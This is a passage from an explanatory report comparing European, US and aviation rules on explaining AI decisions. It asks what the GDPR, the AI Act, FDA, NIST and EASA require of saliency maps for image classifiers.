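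Disclosing an algorithm isn't enough. Covington's *CJEU Clarifies GDPR Rights on Automated Decision-Making and Trade Secrets* (2025) quotes the Court as saying that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. By that standard, a company couldn't meet its duty to explain by sending someone the formula for Integrated Gradients and 50,000 pixel scores.

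The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that a saliency map can be a poor guide to this, but the controller can test it directly by changing the image and running the classifier again. For example, if a classifier rejected a passport photograph, the controller could report that the same photograph without the shadow across the left eye would have passed. A map could help the controller choose which change to test.

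Someone also has to be able to check the explanation. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the customer to receive a list of scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify what the company had told her. For images, the equivalent would be to run the classifier on similar photographs and see whether it behaved as the explanation implied, which a person with only a map of their own photograph could not do.

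Companies may object that such details are trade secrets. The Court ruled that they must then give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law can't exclude the right in every case that involves a trade secret. For complicated image classifiers, the disclosure requirement may be the most useful part of the ruling, since an authority can hire an expert to compare the explanation with the model, which most people can't do.

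### How the two European rights fit together

Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, concludes in its position paper *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that Article 86 therefore doesn't apply where the GDPR right does. It also argues that the 2025 ruling should determine what "clear and meaningful" requires under Article 86, because the two laws use similar words for a similar purpose. It says the explanation should tell people enough to recognise and complain about a possible breach of the AI Act, such as a failure to supervise the system properly.

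AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, published a more sceptical analysis, which argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because it covers only certain high-risk systems and remains secondary to the GDPR right.

Article 86 adds to the GDPR right when a person makes the final decision, as the lecturer did. The GDPR right may not apply then, while Article 86 requires only that the decision was based on the system's output. How much Article 86 adds is uncertain, because the AI Act's introduction and BEUC's summary both describe the right as covering decisions based "mainly" on the output. A lecturer who watched the whole recording and found a phone could say that the decision was based mainly on the phone rather than the system's output.

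The European Commission has also proposed amendments to the GDPR, which White & Case described as still under negotiation after the AI Act's amendment took effect. *The Digital Omnibus*, by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports that a draft compromise among the member states dropped a proposal to weaken Article 22, the GDPR's rule on automated decisions.

### Medical devices outside the EU

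In June 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and the UK's medicines and devices regulator (MHRA) published joint principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. The agencies ask manufacturers to communicate a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic to the people who need this information, including doctors and patients. They define explainability as the degree to which a person can understand an explanation of that logic. The principles aren't binding, and because they cover a device's logic only "when available", a device that doesn't explain individual outputs could still follow them.

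A saliency map could show part of a device's logic, but the principles put at least as much weight on information a map can't show, such as known biases and which patients the manufacturer tested the device on.

In 2016, the US Congress exempted from FDA device regulation some software that advises doctors, provided that they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, so an X-ray classifier remains a medical device even if it provides a clear saliency map.

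The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software recommends that manufacturers tell users about the model's inputs, outputs, performance and limitations. It includes an example model card, a short standard summary of these facts. FDA guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer could follow these recommendations without a saliency map. If it does supply one, US law prohibits false or misleading claims about the map in the device's labelling. Claiming that the map shows why the software diagnosed pneumonia is therefore much riskier than claiming that it shows the regions whose removal lowers the score.

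### NIST's four principles

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four principles of explainable AI in 2021. They are voluntary, and they describe what a system should do without giving anyone an enforceable right:

1. The system provides evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
2. The intended audience can understand the explanation.
3. The explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how it works.
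4. The system operates only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is sufficiently confident.

Almost any saliency map satisfies NIST's first principle, which doesn't require the evidence to be correct. The third, which NIST calls explanation accuracy, is the same as faithfulness. NIST separates this from the accuracy of the decision, so a faithful map can satisfy this principle even if the diagnosis is wrong. A map doesn't satisfy the fourth principle. If a technician feeds a picture of a knee to the chest X-ray classifier, an attribution method will still colour part of the knee, and the colours may not show that the classifier wasn't designed for such images.

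### Aviation

In aviation, the right explanation depends heavily on when someone needs it. In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines explainability as giving people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. It distinguishes explanations for engineers, certifiers and accident investigators from those for pilots and other users during operation.

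Suppose a camera system locates the runway during a landing. After an incident, investigators could spend weeks studying saliency maps of the recorded images, and might find that the system had followed the edge of a parallel road. During the landing, the pilot has only seconds, so a heat map over the windscreen view could be a dangerous distraction, and a plain warning that the system is unreliable in this light would be more useful. In its paper, EASA asks the company seeking approval to work out which outputs need an explanation, when to present it and in how much detail, and to make sure that the explanation is valid.

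EASA's concept paper is non-binding guidance. In November 2025, the agency proposed more formal specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act don't apply directly to aircraft, but the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules.

### What each rule demands of a map

The table compares these rules with three properties of a saliency map. "Silent" means that the rule neither states nor clearly implies the property.

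| Rule | Binding | Faithfulness | Consistency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | yes, once it applies | only through the duty to give correct instructions | silent | deployers must be able to use the output appropriately |
| AI Act, Article 14 | yes, once it applies | implied by "correctly interpret" | silent | people must be able to oversee the system effectively |
| AI Act, Article 86 | yes | silent on the model; the account of the decision must be meaningful | silent | the explanation must be clear and meaningful |
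| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | yes | the procedure "actually applied" | silent | the person must be able to understand and challenge the decision |
| FDA, Health Canada and MHRA principles | no | silent | silent | the information must suit its audience |
| NIST principles | no | explanation accuracy | silent | the audience must understand the explanation |
| EASA concept paper | no | the explanation must be valid | partly, through "reliable" | suitable detail and timing |

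Laws and safety rules almost never require explanations to be consistent. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust, but this applies to their output, so a classifier could comply even if its saliency maps were unstable.

The requirements in the last column are mostly that people be able to understand or use an explanation, not that it measurably improve their decisions. None of the rules sets a figure for how much better a doctor should perform with a map, or how far a score should fall when someone covers the highlighted region. The scorecard by Lago and colleagues is more specific about what to measure than any of these rules, but it isn't binding.

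### Two readings of the rules

The European rules can be read as calling for technical explanations of the model. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, reads Article 13 of the AI Act this way. It says that explainability techniques contribute to transparent operation and directly provide the information needed to explain an output. The Article's wording gives this reading some support, because "where applicable" qualifies only some contents of the instructions for use, and not the duty to make the system transparent enough to interpret. The Act's introduction also says that deployers should be able to understand how a high-risk system works. A hospital probably could not understand how a deep network works from an accuracy figure alone.

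On the other reading, documentation, testing and reasons for the decision can be enough. People can interpret a thermometer if they know its scale and margin of error, without knowing why mercury expands. Similarly, a doctor may be able to interpret "84 per cent" after learning how often such outputs are right, for which patients, and under what conditions they fail. In its 2023 framework for managing AI risks, NIST draws a similar distinction between explainability, which concerns the mechanisms behind a system's operation, and interpretability, which concerns what its output means for its intended purpose. Articles 13 and 14 fit this reading because they mostly use the word "interpret". Article 86 fits it even better because it concerns the system's role and the decision, and a deployer can often describe both without examining the model's internal workings.

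The second reading seems stronger for the AI Act. Lawmakers could have required an explanation of every output, but instead they wrote "where applicable", "as appropriate" and "for example". Useful documentation still depends on testing. If a company has tested its classifier only on films from the hospital that supplied the training data, it can't say much in its instructions about when the output is reliable at other hospitals, and adding saliency maps wouldn't change that.

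The GDPR ruling is harder to satisfy with general documentation about the system, because the person is entitled to know how the controller used their own data. If a classifier made the decision alone, its 94 per cent accuracy doesn't explain how it used that person's data. The controller needs some evidence about the individual case but can choose how to obtain it. Rerunning the classifier a few times with altered images may explain more than a saliency map.

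European standards could eventually settle some of this by defining what counts as sufficiently transparent for a given type of system. They are late, which is one reason the EU gave for postponing its rules for high-risk AI systems. Until the standards are ready, a provider that relies on saliency maps has to decide for itself what to test, and may have to defend that choice to a regulator who reads the law differently.
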